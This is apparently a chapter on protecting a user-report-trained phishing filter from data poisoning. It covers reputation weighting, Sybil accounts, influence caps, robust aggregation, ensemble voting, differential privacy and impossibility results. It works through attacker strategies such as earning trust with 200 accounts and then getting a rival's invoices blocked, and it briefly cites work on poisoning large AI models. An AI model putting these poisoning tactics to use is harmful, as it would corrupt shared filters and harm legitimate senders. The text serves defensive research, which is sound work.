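The operator may have no checked answers for most reporters. In 1979 Alexander Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating people's accuracy and the right answers together, using only the pattern of agreement among those people. *SURF* (Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues, 2020) explains the method and adapts it to user feedback. The method starts with a guess at the answers, such as the majority vote, and measures how often each person agrees with that guess. It then recalculates the answers,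 giving more weight to people who seem accurate, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

Suppose five reporters judge the same ten messages. Ana, Ben and Carla each agree with the majority on nine of them, while Dan and Eva each agree on six. Only Ana, Dan and Eva receive an eleventh message. Ana calls it phishing and the other two call it harmless. If phishing and harmless messages are equally common, the odds that it is phishing are

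(0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 4 to 1

so the probability is 80%, even though Ana was outvoted. In the next round Ana has been right on 10 of 11 messages and the other two on 6 of 11, which raises the probability to 87%. The full method keeps separate error rates for each true label, since some people miss phishing while others see it everywhere.

Multiplying the odds is valid only if reporters make their mistakes independently. When four independent reporters who are each right 70% of the time agree, the probability that they are right is 97%. If one person controls all four accounts, their agreement is no stronger evidence than a single report, so the probability is no more than 70%, and if that person is lying, the reports provide no evidence.

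An attacker with several accounts can also reverse everyone's record. Suppose three honest people and four of the attacker's accounts judge the same phishing messages, and all four accounts call every message harmless. The attacker wins every vote, so the method starts from the answer "harmless" and concludes that the attacker's accounts are almost perfect and the honest people almost always wrong. It then counts an honest "phishing" report as evidence that the message is harmless. The attacker doesn't need a majority of all users, only of those who judge the same messages. Including some messages that reviewers have checked makes the attack harder, because the attacker's accounts then have to match answers they can't outvote.

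Silence causes a similar problem, because counting it as agreement makes the classifier seem to have many independent supporters. SURF, the adapted method, estimates how often each user is too busy to respond. In one simulation with images of handwritten digits, the classifier and the users were each wrong 25% of the time, five users saw each image, and each user had a 30% chance of ignoring it. Dawid and Skene's method recovered 92% of the correct labels, and SURF recovered 98.5%.

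SURF did badly when users were often wrong and the classifier was usually right. With 15 users who were wrong 75% of the time but never too busy, and a classifier that was wrong 25% of the time, SURF recovered only 58% of the labels, while the older method recovered them all. Phishing filtering is close to this case, because the filter is rarely wrong and many user reports are mistaken.

### Learning whom to ignore

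In many workplaces, each document goes to only one person, so the system can't compare several people's answers. *Some people aren't worth listening to* (Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues, 2020) tests a simpler rule for this situation, in which a document classifier scores each user by how often the user's labels match its own and ignores low-scoring users when it retrains. The paper simulates teams of five labelling newsgroup posts or Reuters news articles over ten rounds.

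One user who chose labels at random did barely any damage, even when the classifier trusted everybody. Ignoring users with low scores clearly helped against random labels only on the Reuters articles, when four of the five users were answering at random. One user who consistently confused certain categories did substantial damage. Ignoring low scorers removed all of that damage on the Reuters articles, but only some of it on the newsgroup posts.

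Lockhart and colleagues suspect that some reliable users got low scores because they had corrected the classifier's mistakes in the early rounds. The classifier then learned nothing from their corrections, and their scores stayed low. In a few runs, the results were worse than when every user was trusted.

The case against scoring reporters by their agreement with the classifier is even stronger for a phishing filter, because every report disagrees with the filter and would count against the person who filed it. If the filter were poisoned, the people trying to correct it would also get the lowest scores. The operator should score reporters against reviewers' verdicts, which are scarce but don't depend on the filter.

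### The patient attacker

Attackers can get around any system that weights reporters by their record by earning a good record first. Suppose the phishing filter gives each new account a trust of 0, adds 0.1 for every week in which the account files a correct report, up to 1, and counts only reports from accounts with trust above 0.3. The filter blocks a campaign when trusted reports against it add up to 20 units.

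| Weeks of correct reporting | Trust of each account | Units from the attacker's 200 accounts | Accounts needed to block a campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Impossible |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0 | Impossible |
| 4 | 0.4 | 80 | 50 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 200 | 20 |

For the first three weeks, the system prevents the attacker's 200 accounts from having any effect. After the fourth week, the accounts have a combined weight of 80 units, four times the amount needed to block a rival's invoices. The attacker could also divide the accounts into four groups of 50 and use a different group against each victim, so that no two attacks share an account.

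The attacker can earn this trust with little effort by sending one phishing message a week to all 200 accounts and reporting it from each. The operator groups identical messages into one case, so a single review confirms 200 correct reports. Four messages and four reviews are enough to make all the accounts trusted.

Penalties help only after somebody discovers the false reports. If each false report halves an account's trust, an account at 0.4 drops to 0.2 and needs two more weeks of correct reports before its reports count again. An account at 1.0 drops to 0.5 and its reports still count, so 200 such accounts would have 100 units of trust left for a second attack. Making trust grow more slowly forces the attacker to wait longer, but it delays honest newcomers just as much.

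A more basic fault is that the system rewards correct reports even when they are useless. The 200th account to report a message gives the operator no new information, yet it earns as much trust as the first. Weighting reporters by their record also offers no protection against poisoned data submitted by honest reporters, because their reports are correct.

### Limiting harm to the value already contributed

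In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami base a person's influence on how much their earlier ratings improved the system's predictions. They designed their algorithm, the influence limiter, for sites that recommend things such as books and films. When somebody rates an item, the system records how far the rating moved its prediction. Once the right answer is known, the system credits the person if the move reduced the error and debits them if it increased the error. It then limits how far the person's next rating can move a prediction, so that the damage from a wrong rating can't exceed their accumulated credit plus a small starting allowance.

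If the allowance is c/n, an attacker with n accounts can do at most c of net damage in total, however many honest people take part. This limit depends on mild technical assumptions about the attacker's strategy.

The phishing filter could measure error as the squared difference between the estimated probability of phishing and the truth, which is 1 or 0. With an allowance of 0.001 per account, the attacker's 200 new accounts would have 0.2 between them. If a new user reports a message as phishing when its estimated probability is 0.5, moving the estimate to 0.501 would use the whole allowance, because the squared error would rise from 0.25 to 0.251 if the message were harmless. If the message is phishing, the user earns almost 0.001 in credit and can move the next estimate about twice as far. Credit roughly doubles with each useful report at first, and after eleven it is large enough for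 one report to move an estimate from 0.5 to 1.

The attacker's new accounts can't get a rival's invoice blocked, because moving the invoice's estimate from 0.05 to 0.9 would add about 0.81 to the squared error, four times their combined allowance. Reporting the same phishing message from all 200 accounts also gains them much less credit than before. If the message's estimate starts at 0.5, the accounts can remove at most 0.25 of error, so they can gain at most 0.25 of credit between them.

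This protection requires discarding some information from honest newcomers, whose first reports have almost no effect. Resnick and Sami proved that the amount discarded per honest person grows no faster than log(n/c). In the example, making the allowance ten times larger would reduce the wait from eleven useful reports to eight. They also proved that no equally robust system can do fundamentally better, because an informed person and a lucky guesser look alike until they have rated many items. Therefore, no useful system can withstand an attacker with unlimited accounts, since it would have to discard everything honest people reported.

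The guarantee is weaker for phishing reports than it looks. The limiter bounds net damage, so an attacker can earn credit by reporting fake parcel notices and use it to block a competitor's invoices. This harms the competitor even though the total error may not rise. An attacker who sends the phishing messages they report can also earn credit for correcting errors that wouldn't otherwise exist. The limiter measures only the immediate change to one prediction, but a false label can affect thousands of later messages after retraining. Resnick and Sami leave such delayed effects to future work.

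### Making accounts scarce

A per-account limit helps only if an attacker can't easily get more accounts. Accounts that one person creates to pose as many people are called Sybil accounts. If accounts are free, 2,000 are almost as easy to open as 200, and with a fixed limit per account, they can do ten times as much damage.

One defence relies on fake identities having few friendships with real people. *SocialFilter*, by Sirivianos, Kim and Yang, describes a system in which mail server administrators report computers that send spam. The system weights each report by the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. One of them, reporter trust, depends on how well an administrator's reports match those of friends, and passes along chains of friendship from a small group that the system trusts from the start. If the system fully trusts Maria, rates her trust in Omar at 0.8 and rates his trust in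 Lea at 0.5, Lea's trust by that route is 0.4.

The second number, identity uniqueness, measures how likely an account is to belong to a separate person. An attacker can create thousands of accounts and make them all friends with one another, but has to persuade real people to befriend them. The fake accounts therefore form a dense cluster joined to the rest of the network by only a few links. The system gives accounts in such clusters a low value.

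The researchers simulated the system on a part of Facebook's friendship network with 50,000 users. Spammers made up 0.5% of the users and created up to 200 Sybil accounts each. The system withstood the attack when it included identity uniqueness, but without it, the spammers' reports got much more spam through and caused the system to block much more legitimate mail. Ostra, a rival design that limits how much mail can pass along each friendship link, blocked more spam than the system when each spammer had over 100 Sybils, but it also blocked more legitimate mail.

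Sirivianos and colleagues assume that administrators befriend only people they know and consider competent. Ordinary mail users may not be so careful, and many mail services have no list of friends to analyse. An operator could use records of who writes to whom, but this would intrude considerably on users' privacy. Accounts can also imitate ordinary correspondence, as the warm-up services described earlier show. Stolen accounts are even harder to detect by this method because their connections to other users are real.

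The other defence is to make each identity harder to obtain by requiring a payment, a verified phone number or months of ordinary use. If an account that may influence blocking costs $2, an attacker pays $100 for 50 of them. This would deter someone who sends low-value spam but not someone who expects to steal $10,000. Requiring payment or a phone number also excludes some honest people, although the operator can accept reports from anyone and apply the requirement only to reports that count at full weight.

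These defences mostly make attacks harder, and operators often rely on secrecy as well. Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, observes that operators protect many reputation systems only by hiding their algorithms, avoiding high-stakes uses or looking for outside signs of malice. Hiding the phishing filter's thresholds would help only for a while, because the attacker can test how many reports it takes to get a message blocked.

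### Trusted flaggers in European law

The EU's Digital Services Act gives some reporters a special legal status. The Act applies to online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces, but generally not to private email. According to *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines* (Radel-Cormann, 2026), Article 22 requires platforms to prioritize notices of illegal content that "trusted flaggers" submit within their area of expertise, and to decide on them without undue delay. A national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator, awards the status to applicants with particular expertise.

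*EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that there were 90 trusted flaggers in 22 member states on 6 November 2026, including child protection hotlines, anti-discrimination groups, consumer organisations and private anti-piracy firms.

The law gives these organisations a faster decision but doesn't oblige the platform to agree with them. It would be sensible to treat user reports the same way, by reviewing those from accounts with a good record first. If such an account turns out to be hostile or stolen, this does much less harm than automatically blocking whatever it reports. The restriction to an area of expertise is also worth copying, since someone who recognises fake invoices may know nothing about fake job offers.

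Article 23, as reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Online Platforms*, requires platforms to stop processing notices, for a reasonable period, from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. The platform must give a warning first and judge each case individually. The word "manifestly" protects people who make honest mistakes about difficult cases. The warning is fairer than the hidden scores of Zheleva and colleagues, but an attacker can also learn from it which accounts the platform has noticed.

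Giving some reporters official status leads to disputes about who should have it. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed that Frontex, the EU's border agency, should monitor public social media posts and seek trusted flagger status. Jahangir reports that 28 rights organisations asked the Commission to withdraw these powers, arguing that they would weaken the law's safeguards against government overreach. EDRi's *Trusted Flaggers guide for designation* (2023) had already raised the wider concern that the system could reinforce existing power structures, including state coercion and private power.

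### Newcomers and minorities

Every system based on records gives some honest people less say than others. In the patient attacker example, an account needs four correct reports in different weeks before it counts, so someone who notices two phishing messages a year needs two years. In the study by Zheleva and colleagues, few of the reliable users reported on many days of the month, so most honest people would build a record slowly.

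Small groups may also send too few reports to get a campaign blocked. Suppose 1,000 of the filter's users read Welsh, and a phishing campaign in Welsh reaches all of them. If 0.5% report it, the highest rate across the whole service on an ordinary day, there are five reports. Even with full trust, they add up to 5 units, which is below the blocking threshold. The operator could lower the threshold for campaigns with few recipients, but an attacker could then block a small firm's mail with fewer accounts.

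The scoring method can make the disadvantage worse. If trust depends on agreeing with other users, people lose influence when they correctly recognise something the majority misses, such as an insult that only its targets understand. In the system of Zheleva and colleagues, users who disagree with a mistaken community lose trust and can regain it by agreeing later. This works for occasional mistakes, but a group that the majority regularly misjudges would keep losing trust. Scoring users against reviewers' decisions is better, provided the reviewers apply a written definition and understand the language.

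A reputation system can in principle protect minorities without trusting everyone equally. The protocol in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* limits the losses of every group of honest users at the same time, even if the groups have incompatible preferences. But Christiano designed it for people who repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another, whereas a shared phishing filter has to give each message one label for everybody.

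For the phishing filter, the fairness objection is strongest when trust determines whose reports count at all. It is weaker if a low score only means that a report must be checked first. The operator could reserve 50 of the 500 daily reviews for randomly chosen accounts with no record, and others for languages with few users. The attacker's new accounts would get some of these reviews, but they would gain only a reviewer's attention. Honest newcomers could earn trust without needing the majority to agree with them.

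## Limiting how far any person or group can move the model

Trust scores help the operator decide which reports to believe, but they don't limit the damage when the operator believes the wrong ones. The operator also needs to limit how far any account or group of accounts can move the filter.

### False data can do as much as false updates

Keeping users away from the model's weights would be enough if false data could do much less damage than false weights. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that in one kind of federated learning it can do just as much. In the system they studied, each user n has a local model θₙ, which learns from that user's data Dₙ, and everyone contributes to a shared model ρ. Training looks for the models that minimise

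Σ Lₙ(θₙ, Dₙ) + Σ R(ρ, θₙ)

where Lₙ measures how badly a local model fits its user's data, and R is a penalty that grows with the distance between the local model and the shared one. Because of the penalty, every local model pulls the shared model towards itself. The users' devices send these pulls to a server as lists of numbers called gradients, and the server moves the shared model accordingly.

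An attacker could send false gradients, adjusting them as the shared model changes, or could follow the procedure but supply false data. According to the theorem, if false gradients that settle on a fixed value can bring the shared model to a target, then false data can bring it as close to that target as the attacker likes, and the reverse is also true.

The theorem assumes that each user's loss is convex, which roughly means that training can't get stuck at a suboptimal solution, and that the server uses a constant step size. It also assumes that any user who supplies enough honest data ends up with the local model they want, whatever other users supply. This last property helps honest users, but it rules out any fixed limit on how much one user's data can count.

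The proof replaces the false gradients with false data. Once the gradients have settled, they affect the shared model almost exactly as some fixed local model would, so the attacker could get the same result by pretending to have that local model. Since the system learns any user's local model from enough data, the attacker only has to supply many examples labelled as that model would label them. The system then fits the false local model, and the shared model ends up near the target.

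Farhadkhani and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. Ten honest users had 6,000 images each, and the attacker wanted the shared model to read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. With a penalty equal to the squared distance, the attacker succeeded with 2,000 false examples against 60,000 honest ones. Those false examples included pixel values that no real image has. An attack that used only valid images worked as well but needed considerably more examples.

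It is still worth letting users supply only data, not gradients. The theorem concerns where training ends up, whereas *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) studies how well the trained model carries over to new data. It measures the model's sensitivity, meaning how much the model can change when one honest example changes. If f of n participants are hostile, false data increases this sensitivity in proportion to f/(n − f), which approaches 1 as the hostile share approaches half. When at least a third are hostile, false gradients can increase it in proportion to √(f/(n − 2f)), which grows without limit as the share approaches half. Someone who sends gradients can watch the training and react to it, while someone who supplies data has to choose that data in advance. These results are for convex losses and one leading method of combining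 gradients.

The equivalence theorem doesn't cover deep neural networks as a whole, although Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that it essentially applies to the last layer if the others stay fixed. The phishing filter also has no local models. But the reason data can be so powerful doesn't depend on these details, and a simple average has the same weakness.

### What limits do to an average

Suppose 1,000 honest users each submit a number, and the numbers average 0.2. If users can submit a number of any size, an attacker with no access to the average itself can move it to 0.5 with a single submission of 300.5, because (200 + 300.5)/1,001 = 0.5.

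If the system accepts only values from 0 to 1, the attacker's best single value is 1, which moves the average to 201/1,001, or 0.2008. To reach 0.5, the attacker now needs 600 values of 1, since (200 + 600)/1,600 = 0.5. This is a strong defence if the values have to come from 600 people, but a weak one if a single account can submit them all. The system therefore has to limit both the size of each contribution and the number per account.

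Farhadkhani and colleagues found the same trade-off between the size and number of examples in linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. With the squared penalty, an attacker can move the shared model to any target with one extreme example, but the size of that example has to grow with the number of users. If the attacker uses only examples of ordinary size, the number needed grows with the square of the number of users.

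The labels in a phishing filter are already confined to two values, but the messages have no such limit. After the SpamBayes attacks, Justin Mason suggested limiting the number of words per message. This would restrict how far one message can move the model, just as confining values to between 0 and 1 does.

### Caps on accounts, groups and campaigns

Bursztein advises operators to prevent a small group of users or internet addresses from supplying a large fraction of the training data. He suggests limiting the number of examples from each user, or giving a user's examples less weight as the user submits more.

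In the flooding example, where every report became a label, the attacker's 200 accounts contributed 7,000 false labels a week, or 3.5% of the training set. A cap of one label per account per week reduces this to 200 labels, or 0.1%. The cap would hardly affect most honest users, because they rarely report anything. It would affect a company's security officer who forwards dozens of genuine attacks a week, but the operator could send the reports above the cap to reviewers.

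A weekly cap doesn't limit the total, however. If messages stay in the training set for six weeks, the 200 accounts can supply 1,200 of its labels, or 0.6%. The cap should therefore apply to all of an account's labels in the current training set as well as to new ones.

When forty people report the same parcel notice, the operator also has to decide whose allowance the label counts against. If it counts equally against all forty, each of them uses a fortieth of a label. The attacker's accounts still can't produce more than 200 labels a week by themselves, whether they report separately or together.

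Decaying weights limit an account's influence less abruptly than a cap does. If an account's first label counts fully, its second counts half, its third a quarter and so on, the total never reaches 2, however many labels the account submits. The 200 accounts together would count for less than 400 ordinary labels, or 0.2% of the training set. With weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total has no upper limit but grows slowly. An account with 35 labels would count for about 4.1, and the 200 accounts for about 0.4% of the set.

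One person may control many accounts, so the operator can also cap the labels from each group of accounts that seem to belong together, for example because they share an internet address or were opened in the same hour. If the operator recognised the 200 accounts as one group and allowed that group 20 labels, their share would fall to 0.01%. A university's students may also share an address, so a group cap should reduce the weight of their reports rather than discard them.

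These caps don't affect poisoned messages that honest people report, so the operator also has to limit how many training examples come from one sender or one campaign.

Even 200 false labels may be too many, since the experiments with language models showed that a targeted attack may need few examples. Caps make it much harder to degrade the whole filter, but they don't guarantee the right decision on any particular message.

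### Limiting each user's pull

A cap on the number of labels doesn't limit how strongly those labels affect the model. In the system that Farhadkhani and colleagues studied, each user has a local model, and a penalty on its distance d from the shared model determines how hard the user pulls the shared model. The squared penalty λd², where λ is a fixed number that sets the penalty's strength, produces a pull of 2λd, so an attacker can pull harder by pretending to want a more extreme model. The penalty λ√(1 + d²) produces a pull of λd/√(1 + d²), which never exceeds λ. With λ = 1 and d = 100, the first penalty gives a pull of 200 and the second gives slightly less than 1.

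In the digit experiment, an attack with false gradients took over the shared model under the squared penalty but failed under a penalty with a limited pull. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since Farhadkhani and colleagues tested only one attack and had evidence that it was not the strongest against such penalties. The result is consistent with their theorem, because false gradients and false data are still equally powerful under a limited pull, though neither can reach every target.

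The phishing filter could apply a similar limit without local models. At each training step, the program would add up the changes to the model from each account's labels and shrink that total if it exceeded a fixed size. An account with 35 labels could then change the model by no more than the limit at each step, but 200 accounts together could still change it by up to 200 times as much as one.

Medians also limit each person's influence. Replacing a value of 1 with a value of 300.5 doesn't change a median, because only the order of the values matters. A median is much harder to move when honest people agree. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 honest values are below 0.5 and 100 are above it. An attacker who wants to raise the median to 0.5 has to add about 800 values, compared with 600 for the average of confined values. If 350 of the honest values are just above 0.5 instead, the attacker needs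 only about 300.

A model has many weights, so the median must be extended to many dimensions. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the users' models, and each user pulls on it with the same strength. Other methods take the median of each weight separately, or use a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. All of these are robust aggregation methods.

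### Voting among separately trained models

Another approach is to train many models on separate parts of the data and let them vote. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses a fixed rule to assign each training example to one of k parts, and trains one model on each part. Adding or removing an example can change only one model, and so only one vote. If the winning class has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, an attacker must corrupt more than about (n₁ − n₂)/2 models to change the result. The guarantee applies to a single decision, and it holds whatever the poisoned examples contain.

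The published method assigns individual examples to models, but an attacker with a report button can supply many examples from one account. For the phishing filter, assigning whole accounts makes more sense, so that all the labels from one account go to the same model. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) gives some support for this adaptation, because it extends the voting argument to any kind of object and allows for a separate set of objects known to be clean.

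Suppose the operator divides the accounts among 1,001 models, and 701 models classify a message as phishing while 300 classify it as harmless. If the attacker's 200 accounts corrupt 200 of the models that voted "phishing", the vote becomes 501 to 500 and the filter still blocks the message. The number of labels each account contributed doesn't change this result. If the assignment is effectively random, some of the attacker's accounts will share a model, so the 200 accounts will reach only about 181 models on average.

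However, each model learns from only about 200 of the 200,000 examples. Using fewer models gives each more data but weakens the guarantee.

| Number of models | Examples per model | Corrupted models that a unanimous vote survives | Models that 200 accounts reach, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,001 | about 200 | 500 | about 181 |
| 101 | about 1,980 | 50 | about 87 |
| 21 | about 9,520 | 10 | 21 |

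Only the first row gives any protection against all 200 accounts. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) suggests estimating the largest workable number of models by dividing the size of the training set by the number of examples the task requires. If a usable phishing filter needs 10,000 examples, the operator can have about 20 models, which would withstand a few hostile accounts but not 200.

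Levine and Feizi's guarantees depended heavily on the difficulty of the task. On handwritten digits, they could guarantee that at least half of the test decisions would stay the same even if more than 500 training images were added or removed. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the figure was nine.

They got much better results when the attacker could change only labels. Every model could then learn from all the images without their labels, and used labels only from its own part of the data. At least half of the decisions on photographs stayed the same even with more than 300 labels changed. A mail filter can't rely on this version because the unlabelled data must be trustworthy, and the attacker writes some of the mail.

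Voting need not make training slower, since each model can be smaller. In Wang and Feizi's tests on a large image collection, training 16 small models took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for one large model. But the small models took 119 seconds to classify 50,000 images, compared with 15 seconds for the large model. When the computer processed more images at once, the times were 78 and 14 seconds. A mail provider would need the extra computing time for every message.

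Fewer models may be enough. The usual guarantee assumes that one changed label can reverse a model's vote, which is often too pessimistic. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculated how many changed labels each model could withstand. On CIFAR-10, their calculation gave ten models a median guarantee against 26.5% more changed labels than the usual calculation gave 1,000 models. Their main results are for idealised, infinitely wide neural networks and cover only changed labels, so an operator couldn't yet apply them to accounts that also send mail. A large improvement on voting seems less likely. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence if an unproven conjecture is true and the models learn as efficiently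 as possible from their data.

The guarantee also requires that each account affect only its own model. The labelling process described earlier breaks this rule because it combines reports from many accounts into one label. The operator would have to determine labels separately for each model, using only reports from that model's accounts, which leaves even less evidence for each label. If honest people carry the attacker's messages into hundreds of parts of the data, the attacker can corrupt hundreds of models without using any accounts.

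### Differential privacy as a limit on influence

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a result may depend on one person's data. Researchers developed it to protect privacy, but a model that hardly depends on anyone's data is also hard for one person to poison. A training program M satisfies it with limit ε if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ only in one account's data, and any set of outcomes S,

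P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

With ε = 0.01, adding or changing one account's data can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^0.01, or about 1.01. For a group of accounts the exponents add, so the attacker's 200 accounts can multiply the probability by at most e^2, or about 7.4.

The protection depends on how likely the outcome was before the attack. If honest data would produce a filter that blocks a rival's invoices in one training run out of 1,000, the attacker can raise that to at most 7.4 in 1,000. If the probability was already 20%, the limit is about 89%. The guarantee also weakens quickly as the attacker controls more accounts. With 1,000 accounts, it only limits the increase in probability to a factor of about 22,000.

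The limit of 0.01 applies to one training run. If the same labels feed six weekly models and the attacker succeeds when any one of them goes wrong, the limit for the whole series is 0.06 per account. The factor for 200 accounts is then e^12, or more than 160,000, which is too large to be useful in practice.

A training program usually achieves differential privacy by limiting each account's influence and then adding random noise. In the averaging example, one value between 0 and 1 can change the average of 1,000 values by at most 0.001. A standard method for ε = 0.01 adds noise with an average size of 0.001/0.01, or 0.1, so the system might report a true average of 0.2 as 0.1 or 0.3. With 100,000 values, the average size of the noise would be only 0.001. Strong limits are therefore practical for patterns that very many people report, but not for rare ones.

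*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) agrees that differential privacy gives some resistance to poisoning, but warns that attackers may be able to hide manipulated data behind the noise it adds. This is mainly a danger when the noise is added before the operator sees the data. The phishing filter's operator holds the original reports, so it can inspect them first and add the noise during training.

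### What a small trusted set makes possible

The limits described so far work best when hostile accounts are a minority. When most of the data may be bad, an algorithm can't find the right answer from the data alone. For example, if half of the reports label messages with QR codes as phishing and the other half label them as harmless, each half may be internally consistent, and the algorithm can't tell from the reports which half came from honest users.

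A small set of checked examples can make it possible to learn from untrusted data. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) call this semi-verified learning in *Learning from Untrusted Data*. The learner receives n data points, of which a fraction α come from the target distribution. The rest may be anything, including points an attacker chose. The learner also receives k verified points known to come from the target distribution, where k may be much smaller than n.

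The learner first ignores the verified points and looks for a short list of possible answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. This is possible because bad data that resembles the honest data can't move the answer far, while bad data that is very different forms a separate cluster with its own answer on the list. The learner then uses the verified points to pick the right answer. The number of verified points required grows only with the logarithm of the length of the list. In the QR code example there are two candidate filters, and a handful of correctly labelled messages with QR codes would show which is right.

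Charikar and colleagues proved that such lists exist for a broad class of learning problems, but the answers on them can be inaccurate. When they estimated an average, the error was roughly proportional to σ/√α, where σ measures how widely the honest data vary and α is the fraction of the data that is honest. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, the error is about 2σ if a quarter of the data are honest and about 10σ if 1% are.

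Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, showed that a longer list can make the error as small as desired. For an error of ε, the list needs about exp(log²(1/α)/ε²) answers, up to a constant in the exponent, and the number of trusted points needed to choose among them is proportional to log²(1/α)/ε⁴. Neither number depends on how many features the data have, which matters for mail filters that use many thousands. The result is still far from practical use because it covers only averages of data that follow a bell curve of known width, and the amount of untrusted data it requires grows exponentially with the length of the list. Chen and colleagues also mention that the best way to combine trusted and untrusted data is an open question.

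Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, studied a case that is closer to user reports. Each person gives yes-or-no judgements on r randomly chosen items, and reliable people are wrong with probability p. The learner can recover nearly all of the right answers if the share of reliable people is greater than

1/(2 − 2p)^r

This is 1 in 1,024 for people who judge ten items each and never make mistakes, and about 1 in 357 if they are wrong 10% of the time. The number of checked items depends on the accuracy required but not on the total number of items.

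The number of people needed grows roughly as the number of items to the power r, so 1,000 items with ten judgements each would take something like 10^30 people. With two judgements each, about a million people might be enough, but more than a quarter of them would have to be reliable. The judged items must also be a random selection, which rules out an ordinary report button. A panel like Hotmail's comes closer, although each member judged only their own mail.

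In practice, the operator of the phishing filter can train several candidate filters, for example with and without the reports from a suspicious group of accounts, and use a few trusted messages to choose between them. This works only if the trusted messages include the kind that the candidates classify differently. If the candidates differ only on messages with QR codes and the trusted set has none, a poisoned filter would score as well as a sound one.

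### The cost to minorities

A method that limits the influence of 200 hostile accounts also limits the influence of 200 honest people who know something that others don't. Farhadkhani and colleagues warn that discarding outliers can amount to rejecting minorities' viewpoints, which they consider unethical.

The problem is clearest with medians. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users receive invoices with QR codes, and that each of these users' honest labels would raise the same filter weight by 1, while everybody else's labels would leave it unchanged. Averaging the changes would raise the weight by 0.1, but taking the median would leave it unchanged, so the filter would learn nothing from the 100 users.

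Voting and differential privacy have the same effect on the 1,000 Welsh readers in the earlier example. Five of them report a Welsh-language phishing campaign, so at most five of the 1,001 models learn about it and the other 996 outvote them. With differential privacy at 0.01 per account, the five reports can multiply the probability that the filter recognises the campaign by at most 1.05. The same limit would apply to five attackers, because it doesn't depend on whether the reports are honest.

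Caps do less harm to minorities because they restrict everyone equally and don't discard labels for being unusual. If the five Welsh readers report once a week, a cap of one label per account doesn't affect them.

### What no algorithm can guarantee

Several proofs show that no design can completely remove this conflict. Farhadkhani and colleagues used their equivalence theorem to derive two limits on any algorithm that learns from N users, F of whom are hostile. If F is at least half of N, no algorithm can offer a useful guarantee. If F is smaller, no algorithm can guarantee that the distance between the shared model and the average of the honest users' preferred models will be less than F/(N − F) times the largest distance between any two of those preferred models.

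A small example shows where this number comes from. Ten users each submit a value. Eight submit 0 and two submit 1, and the operator knows that two of the ten are hostile. If the hostile users are the two who submitted 1, all the honest users agree and the right answer is 0. If they are two of those who submitted 0, the honest values are six 0s and two 1s, and the right answer is their average, 0.25. The algorithm receives the same ten numbers either way. If it answers 0, it is right in the first case, but in the second it ignores two honest users' values and is wrong by 0.25, which is F/(N − F), or 2/8.

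The size of this unavoidable error depends on who counts as a participant. If all million accounts count, the attacker's 200 make the factor 0.0002. But if 1,000 honest people press "wrongly blocked" on a given day and the attacker's 200 accounts join them, the factor is 200/1,000, or 0.2.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, proved a related result for attackers who can only supply false data. The unavoidable error grows with the fraction of corrupted participants multiplied by a measure of how much the honest ones differ. They also found that when honest participants differ widely, the same fraction of bad data does more harm if a few participants are entirely corrupt than if everyone has a few bad examples. This is a good reason to limit the influence of each account and group as well as the total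 number of doubtful labels.

*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) makes the much broader argument that large models can't be both highly accurate and secure, because they memorise huge amounts of data from widely differing users, some of whom are fake. Its main example is text, where people would finish the same sentence in very different ways.

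### Replies to the impossibility results

The simplest reply is that honest people don't always disagree much. The unavoidable error is proportional to their disagreement, and people who apply the same definition of phishing should mostly agree. El-Mhamdi and colleagues themselves contrast language models with image classification, where different people usually give the same picture the same label. The reply is much weaker for abuse detection. Farhadkhani and colleagues give hate speech as an example where genuine users will inevitably contradict each other.

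Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, note that the worst-case results allow attackers to cause unlimited disturbance. In their own example, which is closer to this topic, users of an organisation's mail system mislabel spam as legitimate. These users can change labels but otherwise follow the training procedure, which limits their influence on the model. Peng and colleagues proved that if honest participants also differ widely, a plain average does at least as well as the robust methods they analysed. When a fraction δ of the participants is hostile, the trimmed mean's error bound is larger than the plain average's by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2δ)², which is 1.6 when 10% are hostile and 25 when 40% are.

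Peng and colleagues' experiments had ten participants, one of whom gave false labels. When each participant had images of only one digit, the plain average was most accurate, because the robust methods tended to treat honest but unusual participants as attackers. When everyone had a similar mixture of digits, all the methods worked well, although the plain average was noticeably less accurate than the others with the simplest model tested. The best method therefore depends partly on how much an operator's honest users differ. Peng and colleagues' argument also depends on the attacker's influence being limited, and someone who writes the messages as well as labelling them could have more influence. If the phishing filter used a plain average, it would still need limits on the size of each message and the number of labels per account.

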